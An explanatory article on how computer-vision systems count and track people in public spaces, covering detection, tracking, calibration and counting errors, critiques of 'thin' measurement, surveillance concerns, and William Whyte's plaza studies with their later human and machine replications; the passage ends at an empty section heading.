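# Counting People in Public Space with Computer Vision: What the Numbers Capture and How Planners and Police Use Them

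## How a camera turns a street into numbers

Automated people counting uses cameras and software to detect, count and follow people in streets, squares, parks and stations. It applies computer vision, the branch of computing that extracts information from images. The software reduces hours of video to a few figures, such as passages per hour, walking speed, time spent in a place and crowd density. Planners, transport departments, venue managers and police forces work from those figures instead of watching the street themselves.

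The older way to count people, still common, is to put an observer on a corner with a clicker or a tally sheet, usually for a day or less, whereas a camera can count all year. New York City's Department of Transportation announced in June 2026 that it would add sensors at about 80 locations to the 20 where it already had them (NYC DOT, 2026). The sensors count pedestrians, cyclists, buses and other vehicles, and the department expects the data to help it judge street redesigns and divide road space between users. The programme began in 2023 with 12 sensors and a budget of around $100,000, according to the City of New York's *Sensing Street Activity with Computer Vision*.

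New York's supplier is VivaCity, which trades in the United States as Viva. Its clients include Transport for London and Westminster, and it reports deployments in more than 70 towns and cities in the UK, Europe and Australia. Its many competitors include Axis, a Swedish camera maker that sells counting software for its own cameras, and CrowdVision, which sells mainly to large airports. In its slides, NYC DOT (2023) also mentions New York trials with two other firms, Numina and MicroTraffic.

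### From a box to a track

A camera records a square or street as a series of still frames, perhaps ten or twenty a second. In each frame, the software marks every region it takes to be a person, usually with a rectangle called a bounding box. This step is called detection. Hansen, Le and Campos (2024), in *Estimation of Psychosocial Work Environment Exposures Through Video Object Detection*, write the box as four numbers (x, y, w, h), for the position of its centre, its width and its height. Each box also has a class label ("person") and a confidence score. Their detector belongs to a widely used family named YOLO, for "You Only Look Once", which divides the frame into a grid and predicts boxes and labels for all the cells in a single pass, making it fast enough for live video. Whoever sets up the system chooses how confident the detector must be before a box counts. A lower threshold finds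 more people but also mistakes more objects, such as lampposts, for people.

Some systems also fit a skeleton to the figure. The program that Hansen and his co-authors used places 33 key points on the body, and other software can use these points to work out a posture, such as a raised arm. CrowdVision's cameras point straight down from a ceiling, where a whole body is hard to see. Ward, Antonucci and colleagues explain in *Evaluation of the Accuracy of a Computer-Vision Based Crowd Monitoring System* that CrowdVision's software searches for round shapes and uses a neural network to identify which are heads.

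Detection depends on a decent view. According to Axis's manual for its counting software, a person should fill at least 4% of the image's height, and preferably 8%, and move within the scene for at least two seconds. The manual lists human-sized animals among the causes of false alarms, along with a small van emerging from behind a wall, which can look tall and narrow enough to be mistaken for a pedestrian.

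At ten frames a second, a woman on screen for a minute gets 600 separate boxes, which a tracker links together. It estimates her recent speed and direction, predicts where her box should appear in the next frame, and gives her label to the new box that fits best. Many trackers also compare appearance using an embedding, which is a list of numbers that summarises how a figure looks. The label is temporary and arbitrary, such as "person 47", and the positions and times recorded under it form her track.

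Tracking is weakest during occlusion, when a kiosk or another person blocks the view. The tracker then has no box to match and must extrapolate the person's position. In *Beyond Leaderboard Scores*, Wojcikiewicz and Paez-Granados (2026) gave seven trackers identical detections and tested them during gaps in detection. After one second without a detection, the best tracker still had the right label in the right place in 45% of cases, and most of the seven did in under 1%. For counting, recovering a person's old label after the gap matters more than following them through it. One tracker that published almost no valid positions during half-second gaps still gave 79% of people their old label back when detection resumed. The data came from a laser scanner on a robot moving about a university campus, so these percentages will not carry over to a camera on a pole.

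### From the image to the ground

So far the track is in pixels. To report a walking speed in metres per second, the software must calculate the woman's position on the ground. It takes the midpoint of the bottom edge of her box as her foot point and applies a homography, a formula that converts positions on a flat surface in the image into positions on a plan of that surface. Four points with known real positions are enough to determine the formula. *Visual-Motion-Induced Modulation of Pedestrian Trajectories Using Spatially Distributed Multi-Display Signage* (2026), an experiment on how moving displays steer walkers, used four power supplies visible in the image as these points. The method assumes level ground and visible feet. When something hides the feet, Axis's software guesses where they are.

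Installers often set the homography by hand, by matching a shape in the image to a shape on a site map, and small slips grow with distance. Szulc and Iwanowski (2026), in *Analytical Modeling and Correction of Distance Error in Homography-Based Ground-Plane Mapping*, show why. Let v be the row of the image in which the foot point appears and v_h the row of the horizon. The distance from the camera is then roughly

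Y ≈ K / (v − v_h)

where K is a constant for the camera's set-up. Far-off people stand close to the horizon line, so the denominator is small and a pixel is worth a lot of ground. If the calibration places the horizon wrongly by ε pixels, the error in distance is roughly

ΔY ≈ (ε / K) · Y²

An error that misplaces a person by 10 centimetres at 10 metres from the camera therefore misplaces a person by 1.6 metres at 40 metres. For someone walking straight away from the camera, the same error also distorts the measured speed by about 2% at 10 metres and 8% at 40. In simulation, Szulc and Iwanowski needed only three reference measurements to fit a correction curve that cut the distance error by a median of about 90%, although it brought no improvement in 7% of runs.

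### What comes out

The simplest output is a count of line crossings. An operator draws a virtual line across the image, and the software adds one to a total whenever a foot point passes over it. In practice the rules are stricter, because boxes jitter and a person hovering at the line could trigger it repeatedly. *GateTrace* (He, Yu and Wong, 2026) requires a track to pass from a zone on one side to a zone on the other and then go at least a fifth of a body height further within two seconds. Axis advises against putting a line where people are likely to wait, and NYC DOT found in its pilot that placing the lines well takes expertise.

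A zone count, or occupancy, is the number of foot points inside a drawn area at one moment. Dividing it by the area gives crowd density, so 60 people on 40 square metres is 1.5 people per square metre. Authorities set different thresholds for overcrowding. Speed is distance travelled along the ground divided by time. Some systems also report whole paths, or "near misses" in which two road users come close to colliding.

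Dwell time is how long a track stays within a marked zone, and measuring it takes the most decisions. *A Case Study in Responsible AI-Assisted Video Solutions* (Fereydouni, Ebong and colleagues, 2026) measured it in the seating area of an American public market over 18 days in spring 2025. The timer started once a person's box had changed by less than 15% from one detection to the next for two seconds. The researchers discarded stays under one minute and capped the rest at two hours, partly because the system restarted periodically and assigned new labels. Another study could set the minimum at ten seconds or five minutes and report a quite different dwell time.

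The choice of average matters too. On 4 May, a festival day, the mean stay in the market was about 25 minutes and the median just under four, because a minority of people stayed for a very long time. Fereydouni and colleagues suggest that managers consider extra seating when average dwell passes 20 minutes, a threshold that 4 May meets only if they use the mean.

### Errors that cancel, and errors that do not

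Precision and recall are the two standard measures of a detector's accuracy. Precision is the share of detections that are real people, and recall is the share of real people whom the software detects. Both measures also apply to line crossings, where precision is the share of reported crossings that actually happened and recall is the share of actual crossings that the software reports.

Take 1,000 real people and a system with recall 0.9 and precision 0.9. It finds 900 of them and misses 100. Those 900 make up nine tenths of everything it reports, so it reports 1,000 in total, and the other 100 are dogs, reflections or people counted twice. The total is exactly right, with 200 mistakes inside it. In general,

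reported total = real total × recall ÷ precision

and whenever recall equals precision the total comes out correct, however bad both are. Someone who checks a machine's total against a manual total can't see this. The research team behind *Classifying Urban Locations by Cyclist Facility Usage and Directional Alignment* (2026) had a manual count of 1,963 cyclists to compare with, but the count held only totals, with no list of individual riders, so precision and recall were out of reach. When they looked through the images of supposed wrong-way riders they found pairs of cyclists merged into one, and an animal.

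A count can be useful even when recall is low. In *Patterns of Urban Foot Traffic Dynamics*, Dobler, Vani and Dam (2019) ran a detector on tiny images from New York's public traffic cameras and measured a precision of 92% and a recall of 43%. By the formula above, 1,000 pedestrians would show up as about 467. But on the three cameras they checked by hand, the detected number rose in proportion to the true one, and the data showed clear weekday peaks at the start of work, at lunch and at the end of the working day. Such counts can show that noon is busier than ten o'clock on one corner, but comparing two corners requires a hand count at each, because the ratio of detected to actual pedestrians differs from camera to camera.

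That defence fails if recall changes with the number of people present, and crowding does change it. He and colleagues began with video of stadium tunnels, where their system matched 103 of 129 crossings by clearly visible people but only 40 of 138 by people mostly hidden behind others. They then tested three trackers on a public set of crowd videos with every pedestrian labelled. On the first two sequences, the trackers caught at least 98% of crossings when three quarters or more of the body was visible, and between 39% and 47% when less than a quarter was. Loosening the rules afterwards barely helped, because in many cases the software had never produced a usable track. Suppose recall is 0.9 on a quiet day with 1,000 people and 0.6 on a packed day with 2,000. Ignoring false detections, the system reports 900 and then 1,200, a rise of one third when the crowd actually doubled.

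New York's transport department said it was satisfied that its sensors count all types of road user accurately in light and dark. However, the city's project page gives no figure for precision or recall, and the 2023 slides mention some trouble with crowds of pedestrians. Human counts are also an imperfect standard for judging accuracy. Many of CrowdVision's clients want proof of 95% accuracy, but Ward and colleagues report that two people counting from the same video often differ by more than 5%.

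Broken tracks cause a different kind of error. Groups block the camera's view of the woman on the bench three times during her twenty minutes there. Each time, the tracker loses her and assigns a new label when she reappears, so the record shows four visitors who stayed five minutes each.

| | What happened | What the software reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Visitors | 1 | 4 |
| Average stay | 20 minutes | 5 minutes |
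| Total time spent | 20 minutes | 20 minutes, less the gaps |

The detector may have worked almost perfectly throughout, and the occupancy figure is still about right, since the software had one person on the bench at nearly every moment. But the count of distinct visitors is too high and the dwell times are too short, which makes a place where people settle look like one they pass through. Hansen and colleagues found a real case in security footage from a bakery. Four customers came in during one fifteen-minute clip, and one of them stayed a long time. The software registered that customer several times, which inflated the customer count and produced a 58% error in the average stay. Some of the market's many three-minute stays may likewise be pieces of longer ones.

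### Counting a person and recognising one

Tracking and recognition produce different outputs and require the software to retain different information, though people often use the terms loosely.

| Task | What it produces | What it needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counting | A number of people present or passing | Detections and, for passages, a short track |
| Classification | A type: pedestrian, cyclist, wheelchair user | A detector trained on that type |
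| Tracking within one view | One person's path through a scene | A temporary label |
| Matching across cameras | One person's path through several scenes | Overlapping views, or a record of appearance |
| Face recognition | A link to a known individual | A usable image of the face and a stored set of faces |

A system reports only the categories its developers defined. Axis's software distinguishes humans from vehicles, and on some cameras it divides vehicles into trucks, buses, cars, bikes and others. It has no separate category for wheelchair users. In 2023, New York's sensors did not distinguish electric bicycles from ordinary ones. Detectors may also miss some groups of people more often than others.

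Where two cameras' views overlap, software can match people between them by comparing ground positions, since two figures on the same spot at the same instant are presumably one person. Where the views don't overlap, position doesn't help, and the system described in *On-the-Fly Homographies Calibration for Multi-Camera Tracking* (2026) relies more on matching people by appearance embeddings, a technique known as re-identification. Re-identification can follow someone across a district without a name or a face. A plan for the city of Mankato, described in CNHI's *First stages of city A.I. camera system now active*, included software to follow "individuals of interest" from one camera's view to the next.

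Counting people does not require face recognition, and many counting systems do not have it. Cameras that count can also serve other purposes. Security Today (2026) reports that council cameras without face recognition in the London borough of Barnet let control-room operators filter video by specific attributes to assist police investigations, and that the council plans to use data from the same system for urban planning.

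### What leaves the camera, and what can change inside it

Many suppliers now use edge processing, in which a computer inside the camera unit analyses the video so that, in principle, only numbers leave the unit. VivaCity says its sensors discard video within milliseconds in normal operation. The motives are privacy and cost, because video is expensive to transmit and store. Barnet expected to save £600,000 over five years compared with a system built around servers, according to SDM, a security trade magazine.

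VivaCity does keep some footage. It may store up to an hour of video while it sets up a sensor. It also keeps a ten-minute clip from each sensor for as long as the sensor is in place, to test software updates, and with the client's permission it may take sample images to train its detectors. It blurs any video it passes to clients. These amounts are small compared with what a conventional security camera records in a day.

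A system that saves no video can still save other data about people. The public market's system ran on a server at the site and kept no footage, but it stored each person's boxes, temporary labels and times, along with feature embeddings, the kind of data used for re-identification. Hourly totals, individual tracks and embeddings are all "data, not video", but they reveal very different amounts about people.

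The software on a camera can also be replaced. Axis (2021) describes its cameras as an open platform on which owners can install applications from other developers, including loitering detection. Sometimes changing the settings is enough. Axis's current software can count people crossing a line or raise an alarm when someone stays too long in an area, and both options are in the same menu. Barnet added people counting to older cameras, including other makers' models, without replacing them. The lens and the pole stay the same, so passers-by can't tell which program is running. How easily a camera's purpose can change depends on who controls the updates. VivaCity rules out any use of its sensors for enforcement, but this is a promise about conduct and contracts rather than a technical limit, because a device that can locate a person in a zone already has what a loitering alarm requires.

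### Standing in for something else

Cities usually count people as a proxy for something harder to measure, such as whether a square is pleasant, a shopping street healthy or a junction safe. The proxy is only as good as its link to that quality, and someone has to test that link separately from the accuracy of the count. In *Urban-Semantic Computer Vision*, Vanky and Le (2023) object that such figures are thin descriptions, which record outward behaviour without its meaning.

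Some links between the counts and what they are used to infer can be tested. Researchers have used fifteen years of Melbourne's pedestrian counts to estimate retail turnover in the surrounding state, and bad estimates come to light because turnover has its own official statistics. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) cites this work to show how much now depends on these counts. The link between near misses and crashes is harder to test. New York hopes to use near misses to find dangerous junctions before anyone is hurt, which is sensible because crashes at any one corner are too rare to learn from quickly. In 2023, the department's slides still listed among the tool's limitations that it needed further development to identify the critical encounters and relate them to crashes.

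## The argument that counting leaves out meaning

Vanky and Le, who work at Columbia University's school of architecture and planning, argue that almost every urban use of computer vision reduces public life to a few mechanical measures. Planners who work from those measures may come to see a street as a flow to optimise and forget that strangers also mix there. Vanky and Le do not object to counting itself, and they accept that knowing how residents use a square can help improve it.

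### A wink and an outstretched hand

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle drew the distinction between thin and thick description, and the anthropologist Clifford Geertz made it famous. Geertz's *Thick Description* (1973) retells Ryle's story of two boys who each rapidly contract the right eyelid, one because of a twitch and the other to wink at a friend. A camera would record the same movement for both, and Geertz calls the difference between a twitch and a wink "unphotographable". He explains that the winker deliberately sends a particular message to a particular person, in a shared code, without the rest of the company noticing. The thin description "he contracted his eyelid" is true of both boys, while the thick description "he winked" is true only of the second and requires interpreting the movement.

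Vanky and Le use the story a little differently than Geertz does, treating the wink as the thin description and its meaning as the thick one. When they write that computer vision is good at identifying winks, they mean what Geertz would call contracted eyelids.

Vanky and Le's urban version of the wink is an outstretched hand, which may be a greeting to a friend in a park or a signal to a taxi in the street. The hand is easier to interpret, because knowing whether the camera overlooks a lawn or a kerb would settle most cases, and an installer can enter that on the first day. Nothing an installer could enter would separate a wink from a twitch, because the difference depends on an intention and a shared code, and the surest way to find out about those is to ask the boy. Vanky and Le make two objections together, that counts lack context, which more data can supply, and that they lack intention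 and shared meaning. These objections hold up differently against newer work.

### Why the data stay thin

Part of the explanation is commercial, because a company that sells sensors wants one product that works in every city. Sociable behaviour varies from place to place, so the product measures people passing and minutes spent, which are the same everywhere. Many of the customers are transport departments. Traffic engineers have long judged streets by "level of service", a grade for how freely traffic moves, so two neighbours who stop to talk on a narrow pavement count as a delay.

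The small computers used for edge processing also limit how much detail the software can extract. Vanky and Le note that Numina, one of the firms New York tried, deliberately reduces the data it analyses to protect privacy.

The software also learns from images that other people collected for other purposes. ImageNet, a standard collection, has about 14 million pictures in 20,000 categories. Kinetics-700 has 650,000 YouTube clips of 700 human actions, and the largest share of YouTube's content comes from the United States. Cityscapes has 25,000 labelled images of streets, but they were taken from the road, only in German cities, to help develop self-driving cars, so people appear in them mainly as obstacles to avoid.

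Vanky and Le argue for these causes without measuring them. For example, they predict that software trained on American media will make more errors in cultures less like America's. This is plausible, but they don't test it.

### Four photographs of benches

Vanky and Le ran a small test on four Flickr photographs of people sitting on a bench. They used ImSitu, a 2016 system that identifies the main activity in a picture, the participants and their roles. People who work in urban design and planning described the same photographs. Their descriptions hardly varied, and Vanky and Le compared the most frequent one with the system's. The system identified the sitting fairly accurately but missed what each group was doing on the bench.

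The photographers had titled their pictures *Lunch al Fresco*, *Ice Cream Time*, *Texting One Another* and *Blind Date*. Viewers can see the lunch and the ice cream, but no photograph can show that two people with phones are texting each other or that a couple has never met before. The photographers may have been guessing or joking with those last two titles.

The test shows that a system can identify the bench correctly but miss the lunch. It doesn't show how often this happens. Even a system that recognized the finer activity in half of all bench photographs would miss it in all four about one time in sixteen, and these four were hardly a random sample. Vanky and Le acknowledge that the cause could be a missing vocabulary, a poor camera angle or bad training, all of which a later system might fix. The designers weren't producing thick descriptions either. They had only the photographs to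 work from, and Vanky and Le call their answers "already-reductive".

### What they would change

One proposal is to have people who study cities label a collection of images, so that software learns categories that matter in cities. This requires someone to choose the categories in advance or train a large group of annotators. Vanky and Le also suggest letting the software group similar-looking activities by itself, then asking people to say what each group is. That could reveal habits nobody had thought to look for, as William H. Whyte did by watching hours of film of New York's plazas, although the technique was still new when Vanky and Le wrote.

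Vanky and Le's remaining proposal concerns residents, who can't opt out of a camera on a lamppost and seldom have a say in what it measures. Boston's Beta Blocks programme tried out devices openly in selected neighbourhoods, held workshops with the suppliers, and let residents help to define success. A programme like this gives residents a say in what the software should identify, which new labels alone don't do. Vanky and Le describe how Beta Blocks worked but report no results from it.

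### Finding out who is with whom

Liu, Schild and colleagues (2025), in *MINGLE*, built something close to the labelled collection that Vanky and Le wanted. Their system is designed to identify people in street-view photographs who are there together, which a headcount can't do.

The system first uses a detector to mark each person and another program to estimate everyone's distance from the camera. It then takes people two at a time, crops the photograph around them, and passes the crop and the distances to a vision-language model, a type of AI that answers questions about images in words. The model outputs "yes", "no" or "not sure" for whether the two belong to the same social group. Finally, the system merges the pairs into groups and draws a box around each group.

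Human annotators labelled 79,265 pairs of people to train and test the model. They judged 29,716 pairs to be together and 45,029 to be separate, and answered "not sure" for the other 4,520, about 6%. On a test of 2,000 pairs, one of the two best versions found 79% of the pairs who were together, and 65% of its "yes" answers were correct. Half the pairs in that test were together, so a smaller share of its "yes" answers would be correct on a pavement where most pairs are strangers. If only 100 of 1,000 pairs were together, the same error rates would produce 79 correct "yes" answers and about 380 wrong ones. The system can reduce this problem by ruling out people who stand far apart before it runs the model.

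Liu and colleagues tested the detection of whole groups on a separate set of labelled street scenes, counting a group as found if the system's box overlapped enough with the human-labelled one. Precision was 75% and recall 61%. General-purpose models such as GPT-4o scored close to zero, but that comparison is dated. Their makers have since replaced those models several times, and the test required exact box coordinates, which models of that generation were poor at giving.

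The "not sure" answers are most relevant to Vanky and Le's argument, because in those cases a person looked at the photograph and decided it was not enough to answer the question. Liu and colleagues left these answers out when they trained the version described above. When the system assembles groups, it gives "not sure" no more weight than "no". The finished map therefore shows groups and strangers but does not mark where the human judges were unsure.

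The label is also somewhat inconsistent. Liu and colleagues describe the task as finding people who are interacting, but the annotators judged whether two people belonged together. The two don't always match, as with a couple walking in silence or two strangers arguing over a parking space. For a planner who wants to know whether new seating attracts groups, counting groups is still a real improvement on counting individuals. But two colleagues, a carer with her patient and a couple breaking up all get the same label, so the count doesn't show what kind of relationship people have.

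### What a path can reveal

Another approach is to collect limited data and analyse it further. Fereydouni and colleagues, who ran the public market study, present their dwell times and paths as a step beyond raw counts towards understanding behaviour. They divided one camera's view into zones and calculated how likely people were to move from one zone to another. The chance of moving from one shopfront to the seating area was 0.73, while for some zones at the edges the figure was below 0.15. They suggest that the market could turn such figures into an "exposure index" for setting different rents.

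The cameras also recorded people moving in circles near one shop, which the researchers interpreted as a queue that the shop might manage better. That may well be right, and the shopkeeper could check by watching. But people also move in circles when they are searching for a friend or a free table.

Seating, cleaning, staffing and rent are the kind of commercial measures that Vanky and Le expected to dominate. Thin data is enough for some of these purposes, since a cleaner doesn't need to know why the tables are full. But even practical figures depend on which counts are used. Fereydouni and colleagues multiply arrivals by average stay and estimate that the market's workload on the festival Sunday was 6.6 times that of the Thursday before. Using the number of seated stays in their daily records instead of total arrivals gives a ratio of 2.4.

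The routes people walk partly reflect what a scene means to them, and an experiment can show this. In *Invisible walls*, Terwilliger, Di Silvestri and colleagues (2026) placed actors on busy walkways at a university in San Diego and watched whether passers-by walked between them or went around. The four experiments involved 4,911 people. The odds in the table are the number of people who walked between the actors divided by the number who went around, after the researchers' statistical adjustments.

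| What the two actors did | Compared with | Odds of someone walking between them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Looked at each other | Looked at their phones | About a third |
| Talked | Stayed silent | About half |
| Stood 1.5 metres apart | Stood 3 metres apart | About a seventeenth |
| Faced each other | Stood back to back | About one thirty-fourth |

Talking made no further difference once the actors were looking at each other. Distance had an effect partly because a narrow gap is harder to walk through, but a separate experiment with 99 students shows that this doesn't fully explain it. All 22 students who met two chairs in a passage walked between them, but only 6 of the 51 who met two women standing there did so.

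So a planner who saw tracks dividing around an empty patch of paving would have some reason to suspect a conversation. That inference would be much shakier than the experiment's findings, because Terwilliger and colleagues had instructed the actors and already knew what they were doing. Tracks also divide around puddles, and they can stop dividing while a conversation continues. If somebody had walked between the actors in the previous five seconds, the odds that the next person would do so nearly tripled. On one December day, 22 people in a row went around two actors who were staring at each other. Then a group of three walked between them, and so did 12 of the 19 people who came after the group.

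Software measured the paths in two of the experiments, after the researchers had removed its tracking errors by hand. People coded the rest, including who was on the phone and who was walking with whom. The passers-by also relied on outward signs, and they made way for two silent actors as if the two were having a conversation. A machine could learn to use the same signs: gaze, distance and the direction people face. The walkers knew that barging through a conversation is rude, but with enough examples a machine might predict their detour very well without that knowledge.

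About half of Vanky and Le's argument therefore still holds. Better labels and newer models are fixing the problem of missing context, as with the outstretched hand or the lunch on the bench. But even finer categories sort people from the outside, so they don't capture the kind of meaning Geertz had in mind. A human observer with a clipboard who never speaks to anyone misses it too. A planner who wants to know why people like a square, or why others have stopped coming, has to ask them.

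### When more detail means more intrusion

Richer description carries its own privacy risk. A count of 40 people in a square gives no information about any one of them, but a record that two of them arrived together, quarrelled and left separately describes those two people, even without their names. *Vision-Based People Counting and Tracking for Urban Environments*, published in 2026, lists collecting as little data as possible among the principles that researchers have proposed for this work, and richer description requires collecting more.

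Vanky and Le are aware of the danger and mention the New York police's work with Microsoft on cameras intended to pick out "potentially suspicious body language". They propose judging any system by its effect on society as well as by its computing needs and the thickness of its descriptions. But two of their remedies, urban labels and automatic grouping, would make cameras better at reading body language. Public involvement is the only remedy they propose that offers a check on how a city uses that ability.

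Liu and colleagues name surveillance as a potentially harmful use of their method. They tested it on street-view images, but police could apply the same approach to pictures of a demonstration to see who was standing with whom. Errors would matter more in that setting. A planner comparing two squares can tolerate many false groups if the rate is similar in both, but a single false link to a suspect could harm the person identified, whatever the average error rate.

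Still, the thickness of data is a poor guide by itself to how intrusive it is. The tracks and embeddings that the market stored are thin data, yet they reveal more about individuals than an hourly total of groups would. Existing cameras can also make further filming easier to justify. Terwilliger and colleagues obtained a waiver of consent for three of their experiments, partly because stopping people would have been disruptive and partly because surveillance cameras were already in plain view.

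### People as "objects"

In a 2025 *Nature* study, Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, Abeba Birhane and colleagues tried to measure how closely computer vision as a whole is tied to surveillance. The study covers more than 19,000 papers from a leading conference in the field between 1990 and 2020, and more than 23,000 patents that cite them, according to the publisher's announcement carried in Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!*

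The team first read a random sample of 100 papers and 100 patents by hand. In that sample, 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extracted data about people. The researchers then used software to search the full collection for a list of surveillance words, according to 404 Media's *How the “Surveillance AI Pipeline” Literally Objectifies Human Beings*, which covered the 2023 preprint. The number of papers that contributed to surveillance patents rose more than fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s. Trinity College Dublin, where Birhane works, lists the United States, China and the United Kingdom as the leading countries and Microsoft as the leading institution.

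The study also notes that papers often call whatever the software finds an "object", even when it is a person. The bakery study by Hansen, Le and Campos has "Video Object Detection" in its title, but the objects in its footage were customers, so a reader skimming titles would miss that people were involved. Myra Cheng, one of the co-authors, told 404 Media that the habit makes it easier to separate a method from its consequences for people. The term also has an innocent explanation that is compatible with Cheng's point, since the same technique finds dogs and chairs.

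The sample of 100 is large enough for its purpose, since by the usual formula a result of 90% implies a true figure between 83% and 94%. The meaning of that figure is more debatable, because extracting data about people is a broad category that includes systems that stop cars from hitting pedestrians. Luca Soldaini, another co-author, defended the broad view to 404 Media, saying that such cars film people without their consent and that police have requested the footage. The fivefold rise is in the number of papers, not their share of the total, and the conference itself grew a great deal over those decades. A word search may also pick up patents that mention security monitoring only as one possible use among many.

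The study has drawn more endorsement than published criticism. In a commentary published alongside it in *Nature*, Jathan Sadowski agreed that it revealed an intimate relationship between academic research and surveillance. *Abstracted Away* (2026), by a group of AI researchers, describes how reading the study helped make them question their own work. These responses are evidence of the study's influence, but neither tests its numbers.

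The sharpest contrast comes from an earlier count by Acharya, Langenkamp and Dunham (2022), *Trends in AI Research for the Visual Surveillance of Populations*. They used software to identify the tasks addressed in roughly 260,000 computer vision papers from 2015 to 2019, based on titles and abstracts, and classed about 14,000 (5.5%) as surveillance research. They counted six tasks as surveillance, including face recognition and re-identification, and left out general ones such as object detection. They call their approach conservative.

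Much of the gap between 5.5% and 90% comes from different definitions. Acharya and colleagues looked at a paper's purpose, while Kalluri and colleagues looked at the kind of data its method takes from an image. A paper on a better general-purpose detector, tested mostly on pedestrians, is therefore counted only in the higher figure. If "object" often means "person", a search by task name will miss many papers that use the word that way. People counting fits both definitions. Acharya and colleagues include crowd counting among their six tasks because the authorities can use it to monitor protests.

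## William Whyte's street films, analysed by people and by machine

William H. Whyte, an American magazine editor who became an urban researcher, filmed New York's plazas in the 1970s to find out why people filled some and avoided others. Decades later, two research teams compared film from his project's archive with new film of the same four places to see how public life had changed. People coded the film in the first study, and software analysed it in the second. The sociologist Keith Hampton co-wrote both studies, yet the first describes Americans spending more time together in public, while the second describes them meeting less and hurrying more.

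### Watching people sit

From 1961, New York let developers build ten extra square feet of floor space for each square foot of plaza they put at the foot of an office tower. By 1972 the city had some 20 acres of these plazas, most of them nearly empty. Whyte (1980) reports in *The Social Life of Small Urban Spaces* that they averaged four people sitting per 1,000 square feet in the middle of a sunny lunch hour. He showed time-lapse film of the problem to the chairman of the city's planning commission, who agreed that the rules should be tougher. But first someone had to work out what made a plaza succeed, with evidence strong enough to withstand opposition.

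Whyte's small research group, the Street Life Project, studied 16 plazas and three small parks. The researchers mounted cameras overhead, interviewed people, marked sitters on maps and measured ledges. Most of the plazas had similar locations, but at peak times the number of sitters ranged from 17 at one to 160 at another.

The length of ledges, steps and benches came closest to explaining how much people used a plaza, which led to Whyte's best-known finding: "People tend to sit most where there are places to sit." He called the relationship rough and warned that without a control he could not be sure of cause and effect. A plaza's shape and size explained little. Sunlight seemed important at first, because sitters in Whyte's first film of the plaza at the Seagram Building followed the sun across the paving, but when the weather warmed a little in June, people sat in the shade as well.

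People told interviewers they wanted to escape the crowd, but when Whyte used film to plot every street-corner conversation that lasted a minute or more, he found that most took place in the middle of the pedestrian flow. He concluded that people are attracted most to other people. In the five busiest plazas, about 45% of people were in groups, compared with 32% in five of the least used.

Whyte's most detailed record covers one day on a 51-foot ledge at the Seagram plaza, filmed at one frame every ten seconds. It shows 266 sitters who stayed for a total of 3,277 minutes, an average of about 12 minutes each. During lunch, somebody sat down or got up almost every minute, but the number on the ledge stayed between 18 and 21, although there was room for more. People who stayed at least 11 minutes accounted for about three quarters of the sitting time. Whyte spent more than 100 hours at a film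 viewer to produce this one chart, and he wrote that time lapse "does not save time."

### From counted seats to a zoning rule

In May 1975 New York adopted new rules for plazas. Developers had to provide one linear foot of seating for every 30 square feet of plaza. A ledge counted if it was between 12 and 36 inches high, the range in which Whyte had seen people sit, and a movable chair counted as 30 inches of seating. Plazas also had to lie within three feet of street level, because people seldom used places they had to climb or descend to reach.

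Whyte's counts gave the city a reason to require seating, but did not determine how much. In the most popular plazas, the total length of seating nearly equalled the perimeter of the site, and the figure in the law was a compromise. Whyte later wrote that almost any reasonable standard would have worked as well, as long as there was one. The law needed a precise number because a vague instruction to make a plaza "sittable" would have been unenforceable.

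Other parts of the code had less support from the film. Designers wanted to ban long, narrow "strip plazas", but Whyte's data did not support a ban, since some of the busiest places were long and narrow. The city still required a plaza to be at least a third as wide as it was long. Whyte wanted to make food compulsory, but the planning commission refused.

It is harder to tell whether the rules worked. Whyte thought they had made New York the most sittable city in the country, but he had campaigned for them and advised on two of the new buildings. His book also has no systematic count of the same plazas before and after. By 2001 the city had 3.58 million square feet of bonus plazas in exchange for more than 16 million square feet of floor space, according to an essay in Vital City by researchers from the later machine study. Those figures don't measure how many people sat in the plazas.

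### Two thousand hours of coding

Whyte's former assistant Fred Kent founded the non-profit Project for Public Spaces, which kept more than 3,600 canisters of film. Hampton's team spent over 3,000 hours digitising and cataloguing the film. *Change in the social life of urban public spaces* (Hampton, Goulet and Albanesius, 2015) uses steady films from 1979 and 1980 of four places: a block of Chestnut Street in Philadelphia that people mostly walk through, the Downtown Crossing shopping district in Boston, and, in New York, a street corner outside Bryant Park and the front steps of the Metropolitan Museum of Art. The team filmed the same places again in 2008 and 2010, trying to match the time of day, day of the week and weather.

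Coders examined one still from every 15 seconds of film, 9,173 in all, spending about 13 minutes on each. For each of 143,593 people, they recorded gender, whether the person was alone or in a group, whether they were lingering and, in the newer film, whether they were using a phone. Coders identified groups by how close people were to each other and by signs such as touching, talking or moving as a unit. If they were unsure, they played the film before and after the still. They counted a person as lingering if the person appeared in the same area in two or more consecutive stills, and so had stayed for at least about 15 seconds.

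Pairs of coders in training agreed closely on gender, grouping and lingering, scoring above 0.90 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. In later checks, coders again scored above 0.90 on all three, but 0.75 on phone use.

In the table, the earlier figure in each pair is from 1979 or 1980 and the later one is from 2008 or 2010. The last column is the share of people lingering multiplied by their average stay, assuming the percentages count each lingerer once.

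| Place | Alone | Women | Lingering | Average stay of lingerers | Lingering per 100 people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chestnut Street | 66% → 74% | 47% → 47% | 3.3% → 5.0% | 58 s → 44 s | 3.2 min → 3.7 min |
| Bryant Park corner | 72% → 66% | 36% → 43% | 2.4% → 3.4% | 120 s → 111 s | 4.9 min → 6.4 min |
| Downtown Crossing | 69% → 53% | 48% → 40% | 4.5% → 2.9% | 80 s → 210 s | 6.0 min → 10.3 min |
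| Museum steps | 32% → 24% | 44% → 59% | 4.5% → 7.1% | 230 s → 170 s | 17.4 min → 20.1 min |

In three of the four places, a larger share of people were in groups than thirty years before. The exception was Chestnut Street, where Hampton and colleagues attribute the rise in people alone entirely to women. They think the largest change overall was the greater presence of women in public, often with men, and they link it to women's move into paid work.

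Between 3% and 10% of people were using a phone, fewer than anecdotes suggest. On the two streets and at the Bryant Park corner, about nine in ten of those users were alone. Phone users were about three times as likely as others to linger at Bryant Park and five times as likely on the museum steps. Hampton remarked in a summary for the London School of Economics that people often call this "loitering", and that "lingering" would be a better word. Both words describe people standing still, so footage of them doing so can't settle which word applies.

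### Rules a machine can follow

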